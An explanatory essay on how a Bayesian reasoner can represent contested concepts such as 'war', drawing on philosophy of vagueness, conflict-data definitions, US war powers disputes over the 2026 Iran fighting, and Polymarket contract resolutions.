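# How a Bayesian reasoner can represent contested concepts such as war

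## What it means for a word like "war" to have no settled definition

A Bayesian reasoner gives each statement a credence, a degree of belief from 0 to 1, and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose someone asks such a reasoner, "Will countries A and B be at war next year?" Most of the work is the familiar task of predicting what will happen from evidence such as troop movements, alliances, and the mood of the two governments.

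Suppose the reasoner now has a complete and accurate record of next year. A's aircraft strike B's ports for nine days in March, B responds with missiles, 340 people die, neither government declares anything, and a ceasefire mostly holds until December. The reasoner knows every event but may still not know whether to answer yes or no, because it is unsure whether the word "war" applies to those nine days.

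Doubts like this come up in practice. On 3 September 2026, six months into the American fighting with Iran, US Vice President JD Vance said, "I wouldn't call it a war", and added that there was no active shooting at that moment. Popli (2026), in *‘I Wouldn’t Call it a War’*, reported the remark for TIME under a headline noting that strikes continued. In *VANCE SAYS IRAN FIGHT ISN’T A ‘WAR’*, the Associated Press reporter Madhani wrote that Iran fired at Kuwait the same day. Madhani also wrote that officials had earlier moved four dead soldiers and dozens of wounded from the war's casualty totals to a new category, "Overseas Operations", which changed how the casualties were classified but not how they had occurred.

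### Ambiguity, vagueness, context and contestedness

A word can leave a question open for at least four reasons, which people often run together.

A word is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), is "bat". "War" has a figurative meaning, as in "price war", and, more relevant here, a legal meaning and a factual one. Two states that stopped shooting decades ago but never signed a peace treaty may still be at war in law, though they are at peace in every other respect. A speaker can resolve the ambiguity by saying which meaning was intended. Ambiguity is different from generality. "War" covers both civil wars and wars between states, much as "uncle" covers a mother's brother and a father's brother, but that alone doesn't give it two meanings.

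A word is vague when its meaning has no sharp boundary. Even if "war" is given its factual meaning, armed fighting between two states, it is unclear how much fighting is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out that nobody can make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by meaning it that way. Likewise, someone who announces that "war" means more than a thousand deaths has introduced a new technical use, perhaps a good one, and has not settled what the word already means. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also describes a many-dimensional vagueness, in which it is unclear which features count and how to weigh them against each other. Nine days of strikes between two regular armies, for example, score high on organisation and low on duration.

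The same word can have both problems at once. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the example of "harmful", which can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. Someone who settles on emotional harm will still meet cases that are hard to classify.

Dependence on context is different, because the word's meaning stays the same while what it refers to changes with the occasion. "I" refers to whoever is speaking. "At war now" depends on how long "now" lasts, and Vance's remark makes more sense on a scale of hours than on a historian's scale of months. But supplying the context doesn't remove vagueness. "Tall for an eighteenth-century French man" still has unclear cases, and so does "at war at some point between 1 January and 31 December".

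A concept is contested when competent users dispute its proper definition, often because something of value depends on it. They can agree on the facts and know that several definitions are in use, yet still argue that theirs is the right one. In Vance's case, an election was two months away, and Madhani connected the choice of words to it. In *What is War?*, the historian Black (2018) finds many definitions of war but no agreed one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of War* suggests one reason is that a person's definition of war often expresses their wider political philosophy, such as their view on whether only states can wage it.

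In *Clouds and conceptual analysis*, the philosopher D'Ambrosio describes many words as having a cloud of admissible definitions, which agree about ordinary cases but differ about unusual ones. D'Ambrosio argues that this is different from vagueness. The definitions disagree about whether a case must have some feature at all, whereas ordinary vagueness concerns how much of some quantity is enough. If one party holds that war requires a state on each side and the other doesn't, no number of deaths will settle their disagreement.

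### Gallie's essentially contested concepts

The best-known account of such disputes is the philosopher W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), which tries to explain why arguments about art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life continue even after everyone has noticed that the words serve different purposes for different groups. Gallie claimed that the proper use of some concepts inevitably involves endless dispute about their proper use. No argument resolves these disputes, but respectable arguments and evidence sustain them.

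Gallie's model is an invented sport, something like skittles, with no points, no judges and no season. One team relies on speed, another on direction, others on swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they think it plays best, and they try to win over the undecided.

Four conditions are necessary for a concept to be contested in this way. It must be appraisive, meaning that people use it to credit someone with a valued achievement. The achievement must be complex, though people judge its worth as a whole. People must be able to explain that worth in rival ways, ranking the achievement's parts differently. The achievement must also be open, meaning that it can change with circumstances in ways nobody can specify in advance. The fifth condition, which defines this type of concept, is that each party knows that others contest its use and has some grasp of their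 criteria, so using the word means using it against other uses.

Gallie considered the objection that the teams are simply confused, because "the champions" covers two separate ideas, best fast bowling and best straight bowling, that nobody need fight over. In reply, Gallie added two further conditions. All the rival uses must derive from an exemplar whose authority every party accepts, and it must be plausible that the competition between them sustains or develops the original achievement better than anything else would. Gallie wavered on the second condition, granting that the competition might just as well intensify conflict. Gallie's main political example is democracy. Some people rank the power to remove governments first, some equal access to office, and some continuous participation, and many of them trace their idea to the French Revolution.

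*Violenza simbolica e violenza reale* (Salvatore, 2016) calls war an essentially contested concept, which seems about half right by Gallie's conditions. War is complex, people rank its features differently, its forms keep changing, and Vance was plainly using the word defensively. But war is hardly a valued achievement, and it is hard to name an exemplar whose authority all sides accept or to say what arguing over the word would improve. Gallie suspected that no purely descriptive concept could meet the conditions of complexity, rival description and openness. "War" is not a clear counterexample, because using the word implies blame and has political consequences. War easily fits the looser notion of a contested concept.

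Gallie contrasted the rival uses of an essentially contested concept with rival scientific hypotheses. Scientists have accepted methods for choosing between hypotheses, and most theories are eventually defeated, but the rival uses of such a concept never are. This difference matters for a Bayesian whichever label is right. If "war" is like that, a reasoner who waits for evidence to reveal its correct definition may wait forever.

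### Borderline cases and the sorites paradox

A borderline case is one that a word neither clearly fits nor clearly fails to fit, even when all the relevant facts are known. Many cases are doubtful only under a particular method of checking, so they are not borderline in this sense. If newspapers disagree about whether 30 or 3,000 people died, hospital records may settle whether there was a war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls borderline cases "absolute" only if no possible inquiry could settle them, and traces the idea to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce wrote in 1902 that such cases are uncertain because "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate".

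More facts about a nine-day exchange of strikes with 340 dead would not settle whether it was a war, because English speakers have never had to develop a habit of sorting such cases into war or not-war. A ruling would produce an answer, but to a new question in the same words. Some philosophers, the epistemicists, think that "war" does have a sharp boundary which nobody can discover, and even on their view another battle report would not reveal it.

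People can also decide too early that a question has no answer. Where a snake's tail begins can seem like one, until someone thinks of looking for the end of the rib cage. Still, learning that a case really is borderline should change some of a person's beliefs. Someone who learns that a ferry is borderline seaworthy can't go on confidently believing that it is seaworthy.

Vague words also give rise to the sorites paradox, named after the Greek for "heap". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) reports that the puzzle is usually attributed to Eubulides, who asked in the fourth century BC how many grains make a heap. The same puzzle arises for war in a series of year-long conflicts, each between two states, that are identical except that each has one more battle death than the one before.

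- A conflict with 1 battle death is not a war.
- For any number n, if a conflict with n battle deaths is not a war, then a conflict with n + 1 is not a war either.
- Therefore a conflict with 1,000,000 battle deaths is not a war.

The first premise looks true, the second looks hard to deny, and the reasoning is valid, but the conclusion is absurd. The argument also works in reverse. If we start from a million deaths and take them away one at a time, we conclude that a single death makes a war.

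Any such argument needs an ordering along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, steps small enough that no single one seems to matter, and a word that applies at one end and not at the other. Deaths alone don't decide whether a conflict is a war, so the row holds everything else fixed. The natural response is to reject the second premise, but in standard logic that means accepting that for some exact n, a conflict with n deaths is not a war and a conflict with n + 1 is. So competent speakers apparently must both draw a boundary somewhere in the row and avoid drawing one. Pili (2020) finds sorites arguments throughout theories of war.

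### Credences and the rules they follow

To see what this does to a Bayesian, it helps to have the rules in view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* starts from a list of possibilities, exactly one of which holds. Credences in them are never negative and sum to 1. By additivity, the credence in a statement is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. A conditional credence, the credence in H supposing E, is a ratio:

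P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

Bayes' rule follows from it:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

When the reasoner learns E and nothing more, it sets the probability of every possibility that conflicts with E to zero and multiplies the remaining probabilities by the same factor so that they sum to 1.

Say the reasoner sorts next year into three possibilities, and then learns that B has called up its reserves.

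| Next year | Credence before | Probability of a call-up | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale fighting | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Limited strikes | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| No fighting | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

The products sum to P(E) = 0.26, and dividing each by 0.26 gives the last column. By additivity, the credence in fighting of some kind rises from 0.40 to 0.77.

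Full-scale fighting clearly counts as *war* and no fighting clearly doesn't, but limited strikes are borderline. If they count, the credence in war is 0.77, and if they don't, it is 0.31. Before the call-up, the two figures were 0.40 and 0.10, so updating correctly on good evidence has widened the gap. If the full record of the year showed only limited strikes, the figures would be 1 and 0.

A common defence of these rules appeals to betting. Someone with credence 0.75 in "A and B will be at war" and 0.30 in its denial should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if there is a war, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if there isn't. They would then spend $105 and get back $100 whether or not there is a war. But the argument assumes that exactly one of the two bets pays, and therefore that a resolver, the person or body that rules whether a statement came true, can always tell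 which.

This rests on the standard assumption, called bivalence, that every statement is either true or false. *Probability and nonclassical logic* (Williams 2013) shows how deeply ordinary probability depends on it. A statement has a truth value of 1 in possibilities where it is true and 0 in those where it is false. Its probability is the average of these values, weighted by the credence in each possibility. Williams interprets the 1s and 0s as the credences that an all-knowing agent should have. For "A and B are at war", that credence is 1 under full-scale fighting and 0 under no fighting. Under limited strikes there is no obvious number, because an all-knowing agent is in the same position as the reasoner with the complete record of next year.

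### Four answers

There are four main proposals for what to do about the missing number.

- Choose one definition in advance, preferably an operational definition, meaning one stated as a measurable test such as a minimum number of battle deaths, and give a credence to the precise statement that results.
- Keep several candidate definitions, each a precise rule that settles every case, give each a weight so that the weights sum to 1, and average the credences that they produce.
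- Let truth come in degrees, so that "A and B are at war" can have a degree of truth strictly between 0 and 1 even when no information is missing.
- Give up ordinary probabilities for borderline cases, either by letting the credences in a statement and its denial sum to less than 1 or by replacing the single credence with a set of probabilities.

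## Choosing one definition in advance

People who need numbers they can check, such as social scientists, decision analysts and betting platforms, mostly define "war" before they ask how likely one is.

The reasoner who learned of B's call-up, and ended with credences of 0.31 in full-scale fighting and 0.46 in limited strikes, can do the same. Suppose "war" now means fighting that kills at least 1,000 people within the year. If the reasoner thinks full-scale fighting would pass that mark 95% of the time and limited strikes 5% of the time, its credence in war is:

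0.31 × 0.95 + 0.46 × 0.05 ≈ 0.32

With a threshold of 25 deaths, which full-scale fighting would certainly meet and limited strikes would meet nine times in ten, the credence is about 0.72. Either figure is an ordinary probability, and the statement's denial has the remaining probability. If the year brings nine days of strikes and 340 deaths, the statement with the high threshold is false and the one with the low threshold is true, so bets on both can be settled without deciding what war is.

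### Explication and the clarity test

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap defended this practice in general terms in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), calling it "explication". Explicating an inexact concept means replacing it, for some purpose, with an exact one. Physicists did this when they replaced the concept of warmth with temperature. Zoologists did it when they replaced the everyday concept of fish, which covered all animals that live in water, including whales, with one limited to cold-blooded animals with gills.

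Carnap judged a replacement concept by four requirements. It should resemble the old concept in most of the cases where people used it, and it should have exact rules of use. It should be fruitful, meaning that it helps people state many general laws, and it should be as simple as the other requirements allow. The resemblance can be fairly loose. Zoologists could stop counting whales as fish because animals with gills have much more in common with each other than animals that live in water do.

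Carnap also thought it made sense to ask whether one explication serves its purpose better than another, but little sense to ask whether an explication is correct. A Bayesian can therefore avoid the endless disputes Gallie described by choosing a definition that suits the purpose and stating which one it is.

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that choosing a definition in advance changes the subject, because someone puzzled by an everyday concept gets an answer about a different, tidier one. Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred jobs, but that a special tool works better for some jobs. Which of them is right depends on the purpose. A statistician counting wars per decade needs a fixed definition, but a citizen who asks whether the country is at war may mean the word in its ordinary sense.

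Decision analysts, who help firms and governments choose under uncertainty, have a practical version of Carnap's demand for exactness, which Ronald Howard of Stanford University called the clarity test. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past and future, but refuses to exercise judgement, could answer it without asking what it means.

The question "Will A and B be at war next year?" fails the test because the clairvoyant couldn't tell whether cases like the nine days of strikes count as war. "Will fighting between the armed forces of A and B kill at least 1,000 people between 1 January and 31 December?" nearly passes, though the clairvoyant might need to ask whether to count a soldier who is wounded in December and dies in February.

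Without a shared test, forecasters often waste effort disagreeing over what "war" means. Two who give it probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 may expect exactly the same events. Once they share a test, any remaining disagreement is about what will happen, and evidence can resolve it. Other researchers can repeat the count, and anyone can score the forecasts afterwards. Fixing the test early also stops people from choosing a definition once they know which one makes their forecasts look best.

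### Definitions of war in use

Many statistical studies take their definition of war from the Correlates of War project, which the political scientist J. David Singer started at the University of Michigan in 1963. The project defines a war between states as sustained combat between the organised armed forces of at least two states that kills at least 1,000 combatants within twelve months, not counting civilian deaths. A state counts as a participant if it loses at least 100 combatants or sends at least 1,000 into active combat.

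The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, at Uppsala University in Sweden, defines an "armed conflict" as a dispute over government or territory in which two parties, at least one of them the government of a state, use armed force and cause at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. It calls the conflict a "war" in any year with at least 1,000 such deaths. Both counts include civilians killed in the fighting.

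Whether a conflict counts as a war can depend on how a definition groups deaths by date. If fighting kills 600 soldiers in December and 600 in January, neither calendar year reaches Uppsala's threshold for war, but the twelve-month window of the Correlates of War includes all 1,200 deaths.

International lawyers use a much lower threshold. In 1995 the Appeals Chamber of the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered whether the tribunal could try Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes against prisoners and civilians. It held that an armed conflict exists whenever states resort to armed force against each other. Violence within a state counts only if it is protracted and involves organised groups. The chamber required no minimum number of deaths, and it held that the law of armed conflict continues to apply after the fighting stops, until a general conclusion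 of peace. A low threshold makes sense here because it determines when legal protections for prisoners and civilians begin.

The simplest test is whether a state has declared war. The Hague Convention of 1907 required states to give explicit warning before they began hostilities, by a declaration of war or an ultimatum. The US Congress last declared war in June 1942, against Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, so the United States fought no war in Korea, Vietnam or Iraq by this test. The definition passes the clairvoyant test, since someone who knew all the facts could apply it without further judgment. But it does poorly on Carnap's requirement that a precise concept resemble the ordinary one it replaces, because most people call those conflicts wars.

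American law also uses the term "hostilities". Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and withdraw them within 60 days of the report unless Congress authorises the fighting. Congress did not define the word. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) sets out two readings. In its report on the law, the House committee took "hostilities" to be broader than "armed conflict", and to include a confrontation in which no shots had been fired but there was a clear and present danger of fighting. In 1975 the State Department told Congress that the word meant American units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces".

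### The 2026 fighting with Iran

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire began on 7 April, while the US Navy continued to blockade Iranian ports. By early May, according to Just Security, 13 American service members and thousands of people in Iran had died. Applying each definition to those facts gives the following results.

| Definition | 28 February to 7 April | Ceasefire, with the blockade in force |
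|---|---|---|
| Correlates of War | War, if at least 1,000 of the dead were combatants | Probably not, without sustained combat |
| Uppsala | War, if the dispute concerned government or territory | The same label, which covers the whole of 2026 |
| Tadić | Armed conflict from the first strike | Armed conflict until a general conclusion of peace |
| Declared war | No | No |
| "Hostilities", House report of 1973 | Yes | Yes |
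| "Hostilities", State Department letter of 1975 | Yes | Only during exchanges of fire |

The Uppsala row's condition that the dispute be about territory or government is easy to overlook. The State Department's statement of 21 April, which appears in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), gives the aims of the attack as destroying Iran's missiles, missile production and navy, and keeping it from ever having nuclear weapons. None of these aims is a claim to territory, and none is plainly about who governs Iran. A coder therefore has to decide whether the dispute qualifies, however many people died.

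The US government's classification varied with the law at issue. In that April statement, the State Department's Legal Adviser, Reed Rubinstein, called the operation "only the latest round of an ongoing international armed conflict with Iran". He dated the conflict to June 2025 at the latest (quoted in the Open Legal Blog Archive's *Laws of war*, 2026) and argued that it had not ended before the February attack. If he was right, the attack continued that conflict rather than starting a new one.

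Ten days later, on 1 May, the administration needed the fighting to be over because the 60-day clock ran out that day. The clock had started with the president's notification on 2 March, as CBS News reported. In a letter to Congress on 1 May, Trump wrote that there had been no exchange of fire since 7 April and that the hostilities "have terminated", according to Roll Call's *Hostilities with Iran terminated, Trump says in war powers letter* (2026). At a political event the same day, he said "We're in a war" and mentioned advice to use "military operation" instead to avoid legal problems.

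Thirty-eight senators objected in a letter of 7 June (Office of Senator Kelly, 2026). They contrasted the claim of 1 May with Rubinstein's own criteria, under which a ceasefire or peace talks don't by themselves end an armed conflict. They also cited the commander of US forces in the region, who had acknowledged in May that an international armed conflict continued because of the blockade.

Whether the administration contradicted itself depends on the reading of "hostilities". If the word is broader than "armed conflict", as the House committee intended, then a continuing armed conflict implies continuing hostilities, and Rubinstein's statement contradicts Trump's letter. The 1975 reading allows both to be true, but only if military units were not exchanging fire. Just Security points out that a US destroyer fired on and disabled an Iranian vessel on 19 April, and that the chairman of the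 Joint Chiefs of Staff said on 5 May that Iran had attacked US forces more than ten times since the ceasefire. The first incident may not count as an exchange of fire between military units, but the attacks on US forces are much harder to reconcile with the letter.

In July Trump notified Congress that hostilities had resumed on the 7th, which opened a new 60-day window (The Straits Times, *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*, 2026). The senators had already argued that the law has no provision for pausing the count.

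Earlier presidents had also interpreted "hostilities" flexibly. The Reagan administration treated its clashes with Iran in 1987 and 1988 as separate incidents, each with its own time limit. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya were no longer hostilities, because the mission, the risk to American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. This kind of argument is common when a legal term has consequences, especially if the statute doesn't define it.

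### How the definition changes research on civil war

Researchers' findings can depend on how they define war. *Greed and Grievance in Civil War* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2004) covers 79 civil wars between 1960 and 1999, while *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) covers 127 between 1945 and 1999. The longer period explains part of the gap. The rest comes from rules such as whether 1,000 people must die in one year or over the whole conflict.

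The political scientist Nicholas Sambanis compared about a dozen such codings in *What Is Civil War?* (2004). Most used a threshold near 1,000 deaths, but they differed on the period in which the deaths must occur, how much resistance the weaker side must offer, and how long a lull must last before renewed fighting counts as a new war. Sambanis then ran similar statistical models on the different lists. The estimated effects of supposed causes varied widely, and the estimates for why wars continue varied more than those for why they start.

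Sambanis concluded that nobody can code civil wars without some ad hoc rules, and proposed a set. Under these rules, a war begins in the first year with at least 500 to 1,000 deaths. If a conflict's first year falls short of that, the war is still dated to that year if deaths reach 1,000 within three years. The first rule gives a range because records are poor, which leaves the definition slightly vague.

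Studies of civil war differ in their periods and statistical models as well as their definitions, so it is hard to tell which difference produces a conflicting result. Hegre and Sambanis tried to separate these differences in *Sensitivity Analysis of Empirical Results on Civil War Onset* (2006) by holding the definition and period fixed while testing 88 variables that other researchers had used to explain civil war. They kept a few basic variables, including population and income, in every model and added the others in a very large number of combinations. They counted a variable as robust if its estimated effect had the same sign in nearly all the models.

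Hegre and Sambanis found robust links between civil war and large populations, low incomes, slow growth, recent political instability, small armies, rough terrain, and war-prone, undemocratic neighbours. They also compared full civil wars with the broader class of conflicts that meet Uppsala's threshold of 25 deaths. Ethnic diversity had a robust link to this broader class but not to full civil wars.

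A researcher who asks whether ethnic diversity makes civil war more likely needs to settle the threshold for civil war first, though the threshold matters less for questions about poverty. This is a good reason to write definitions down but a weaker reason to use only one, because a researcher with a single list of wars could not have found out which results depended on the definition.

### Whether the United States invaded Venezuela

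Betting platforms face the same problem, and money depends on the definition they choose. On Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so a price of 7 cents on the dollar implies a probability of about 7%. One contract covered whether the United States would invade Venezuela. According to the text in Accrue's *Will the U.S. invade Venezuela by...?*, it paid Yes if the US "commences a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela" by the deadline, as determined by a consensus of credible sources.

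On 3 January 2026, US special forces seized the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro, from his compound in Caracas. Quartz reported that the raid killed 75 people, and Trump said that the United States would "run" the country. By then, people had traded more than $10.5 million on whether the United States would invade Venezuela, most of it on whether it would do so by 31 January.

Polymarket ruled that a "snatch-and-extract mission" did not qualify as an invasion. Brow's *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as 'No'* reproduces a note in which the company added that Trump's remark about running Venezuela, made while referring to talks with its government, did not by itself change the ruling. The price of Yes fell below 5 cents. One trader complained that Polymarket was redefining words at will, and that it was absurd to deny that a military incursion and the kidnapping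 of a head of state amounted to an invasion.

SAN's *What's an invasion?* quotes Merriam-Webster's definition, an "incursion of an army for conquest or plunder", which gives the trader some support. But its purpose clause raises much the same doubt as the contract does, and the contract's wording was published before the raid. The January and March contracts both resolved to No. Trading across all the deadlines eventually reached $14.2 million.

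A companion contract, on whether US forces would be in Venezuela by 31 January, had the opposite outcome. It paid Yes if active US military personnel physically entered the country's land territory. Special forces counted, but intelligence operatives, contractors and flights through Venezuelan airspace did not. Accrue's *US forces in Venezuela by...?* records $6.4 million of trading on that deadline and a final outcome of Yes.

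In the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, prosecutors allege that a soldier who helped plan and carry out the raid bet about $33,000 on several Venezuela contracts beforehand and made about $410,000. The indictment lists Yes bets on both the "forces" and "invade" contracts. If the allegations are true, the soldier was about as close to Howard's clairvoyant as a bettor can get. Knowing the plan was enough to win on "forces", where the test was physical entry, but not to determine how Polymarket would apply the phrase "intended to establish control" in the "invade" contract.

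### Whether the peace with Iran was permanent

The contract on peace between the United States and Iran was worded more carefully but led to a larger dispute. It required a "permanent peace deal". According to Accrue's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by...?*, Polymarket defined this as any agreement explicitly indicating that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or using equivalent language. Explicitly temporary agreements did not qualify. A deal would count if both countries signed or formally adopted a written agreement, or if both governments clearly and publicly confirmed that they had one.

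Both countries announced an agreement over the weekend of 13 and 14 June 2026. By Monday 15 June, traders had put more than $345 million into the question across its deadlines, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). That Monday was one of the deadlines.

The memorandum contained evidence for both sides. It declared an "immediate and permanent end to military operations", but it also committed the parties to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days, as CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?* reported. Traders who had bet on No argued that the planned negotiations made it an interim arrangement, and that nobody had formally signed it until 17 June, two days late.

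The point about the signature is weak because the contract also accepted public confirmation. Trump had announced that the deal was complete, and Iran's Supreme National Security Council had confirmed that the two countries had finalised a memorandum, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). The argument about permanence was stronger, because on 17 June Trump described the document as a memorandum of understanding and said, "If I don't like it, we'll go back to shooting at them".

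Polymarket sends disputes like this to UMA, a system in which holders of a cryptocurrency vote on the answer, with votes weighted by how many tokens they hold. The result was Yes. By then, total trading on the question had reached $478.91 million, including $177.37 million on the 15 June deadline.

The losers blamed the voting system. According to CTech, one calculated that the seven largest holders controlled 50.3% of the votes and all chose Yes. Some voters also appeared to hold bets on the outcome, which is a conflict of interest. But the concentration of votes doesn't obviously explain the result. While voting was still open, The Block reported that more than 99% of voting power supported Yes. If that share held, almost all the smaller holders voted Yes too, though some may have followed the large ones.

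The fighting resumed on 7 July, about three weeks after the signing. The voters may still have applied the contract correctly, because it concerned what the agreement stated and not how long the peace would last. But many people who looked at the market price in June presumably wanted to know whether the war was over, and a credence of 0.99 in the contract's version of a permanent peace would have been a poor guide to that.

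### What a written definition still settles

In both disputes, writing a definition led people to argue about its wording. In the Venezuela dispute, they argued about what "intended to establish control" covers rather than what an invasion is. The contracts also didn't match the everyday questions. The Venezuela contract was narrower than many traders' idea of an invasion, while the Iran contract was broad enough to pay out on a peace that soon collapsed.

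Defenders of crisp definitions can reply that the contract still narrowed the argument about the Maduro raid to one clause. Without it, two people could disagree about troop numbers, deaths, legality, duration and motive, and about which of these matter. Anyone who disliked the clause could read it in advance and decline to bet.

The clarity test would also have revealed the problem. A clairvoyant who refuses to exercise judgement could report whether soldiers set foot on Venezuelan soil, but would have to ask what counts as intending to establish control, or as language "clearly signaling" a lasting end to hostilities. On this view, the drafters failed to apply the method thoroughly, though the "forces" contract shows that they could have.

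That reply is right about drafting, but better drafting can change the question. Purpose is part of what separates an invasion from a rescue mission or a commando raid, so a test that drops purpose is easier to apply but further from the original question. Drafters also can't foresee every case. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most empirical concepts have an "open texture", meaning that however carefully people define them, an unexpected case can arise that the definition doesn't settle.

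Asking several precise questions at once avoids some of this loss. By the end of January 2026, a reader of Polymarket's contracts could learn that US forces had entered Venezuela, that Maduro was out of power, and that, in the platform's judgement, no offensive to control territory had begun. Together, those answers describe the raid better than any one alone. A reader who still wants a single credence in "the United States invaded Venezuela" has to decide how much weight to give each definition.

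## Spreading probability over several definitions

Suppose a reasoner must forecast whether A and B will be at war next year but doesn't know which definition of war applies. Instead of choosing one definition, it can take a weighted average of the probabilities of war under several candidate definitions. The calculation below uses invented numbers.

| Candidate definition | Weight | Chance that next year's events satisfy it | Weight × chance |
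|---|---|---|---|
| Any armed force between the two states | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.060 |
| Fighting that kills at least 25 people | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Fighting that kills at least 1,000 people | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.016 |
| A declaration of war | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.122 |

Each chance is an ordinary forecast about a precisely defined event. The weights are new, and it is less obvious what they measure.

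### The formula

Call a complete description of how the year might go a possible world, and write P(v) for the credence in world v. A candidate definition d is a function that takes a possible world and returns 1 if A and B are at war in it by that definition, and 0 if they aren't. The chance that events satisfy d is the total credence in the worlds where d returns 1:

P(d is satisfied) = Σ P(v) × d(v), adding over all worlds v

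The reasoner is unsure about the definition as well as the world, so it needs a credence P(v, d) in every combination of the two. "A and B are at war" is true in a combination if d(v) = 1, which gives:

P("war") = Σ P(v, d) × d(v), adding over all worlds v and definitions d

Suppose that the choice of definition and the course of events carry no information about each other. Then P(v, d) = w(d) × P(v), where w(d) is the weight on d, and the sum reduces to the one in the table:

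P("war") = Σ w(d) × P(d is satisfied), adding over all definitions d

That supposition can fail, because people's use of words is part of the world. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, points out that differences in meaning and differences in the facts separate cleanly only in simple examples. In "A and B will be at war, and both governments will call it a war", the use of the word "war" affects both what the first half means and whether the second half is true. A year of heavy fighting might also change which definition people use. The reasoner then has to replace each chance in the table with the chance that events satisfy d given that d is the definition in force. Williamson still thinks independence is a reasonable starting point, and compares it to treating an object's shape and colour as independent while knowing this isn't strictly correct.

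### Precise languages and sharpenings

The idea goes back at least to the philosopher David Lewis. In *General Semantics* (1970), he suggested two ways of handling vague words, one of which is to treat languages as perfectly precise and say that a population's habits select "not a point but a fuzzy region in the space of precise languages". On this account, the habits of English speakers fit many precise languages that differ only slightly, for example in where "war" begins.

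Lewis's other suggestion treats vagueness as part of the meanings of words. He pretended that only "cool" and "warm" were vague, and called the temperature that separates cool things from warm things a delineation. "This is cool" is true at some delineations and false at others. If a measure assigns a size to each set of delineations, and the set of all delineations has size 1, then the sentence is true to degree 0.7 when the set of delineations that make it true has size 0.7. Many words need more than one boundary. "Green" has one with blue and another with yellow, and "war" would need boundaries for deaths, duration and the kinds of groups that can fight one.

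The philosopher Hans Kamp made a similar proposal in 1975. *Partial Models, Supervaluation and Degrees of Truth* (Kennedy, 2006) explains his proposal this way. A vague word's meaning can be completed in many ways, each of which decides every case, and a sentence's degree of truth is the probability of the completions that make it true.

Lewis and Kamp were mainly interested in grammar, especially comparatives such as "cooler than". The linguist Daniel Lassiter made their idea explicitly Bayesian in *Vagueness, Interpretation, and Probabilistic Belief*. A listener can never know which precise language a speaker is using, so Lassiter replaced Lewis's fuzzy region with a probability distribution over precise languages. The probability that something "counts as" tall is the sum of the probabilities of all the languages in which "tall" applies to it. This is the same as the formula for "war"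 when the facts are already known.

*Vagueness, Probability, and Linguistic Representation*, a conference draft, takes a similar approach to "tall". It spreads probability over thirteen possible minimum heights, from 5'5" to 6'5", with most of it near the middle. A person of 5'9" counts as tall with probability 0.13, a person of 5'11" with probability 0.5, and a person of 6'2" with probability 0.96. The probability rises with height in steps, which become a smooth curve if the possible minimums are closer together. Lassiter considers this gradual change the mark of a vague word, because no plausible boundary is right next to an implausible one.

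By that standard, the four definitions of "war" are a crude list. Anyone who gives weight to thresholds of 25 and 1,000 deaths should also give some to 100 and 400. A fuller model would spread the weight over all the thresholds in between, so the credence that a conflict counts as a war would rise smoothly with the number of deaths. But the requirement of a declaration doesn't fall anywhere on that scale. It differs from the death thresholds in which features matter, and D'Ambrosio separates this kind of difference from ordinary vagueness. The same set of weights has to cover both the vagueness and the difference in features.

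### What the reasoner learns from events and from usage

Suppose that by the end of the year A and B have fought one clash, 60 people have died, and neither side has declared war. The clash meets the any-force and 25-death definitions but not the other two, so the reasoner's credence that A and B were at war is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The reasoner knows everything that happened and is uncertain only about what "war" means.

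Then a speaker who knows the same facts says, "That was a war." If the speaker uses one of the four definitions and applies it without mistakes, it can't be the 1,000-death or declaration definition. Bayes' rule sets the weights of those two to zero and rescales the other two to 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

This affects forecasts about other countries. C and D are a second pair, with the same chances of fighting as A and B had. The credence that they will be at war, in this speaker's sense, was 0.122 and is now:

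0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.21

The reasoner has learned only that the speaker applies the word "war" to milder conflicts than it had thought, so it expects no more violence between C and D than before.

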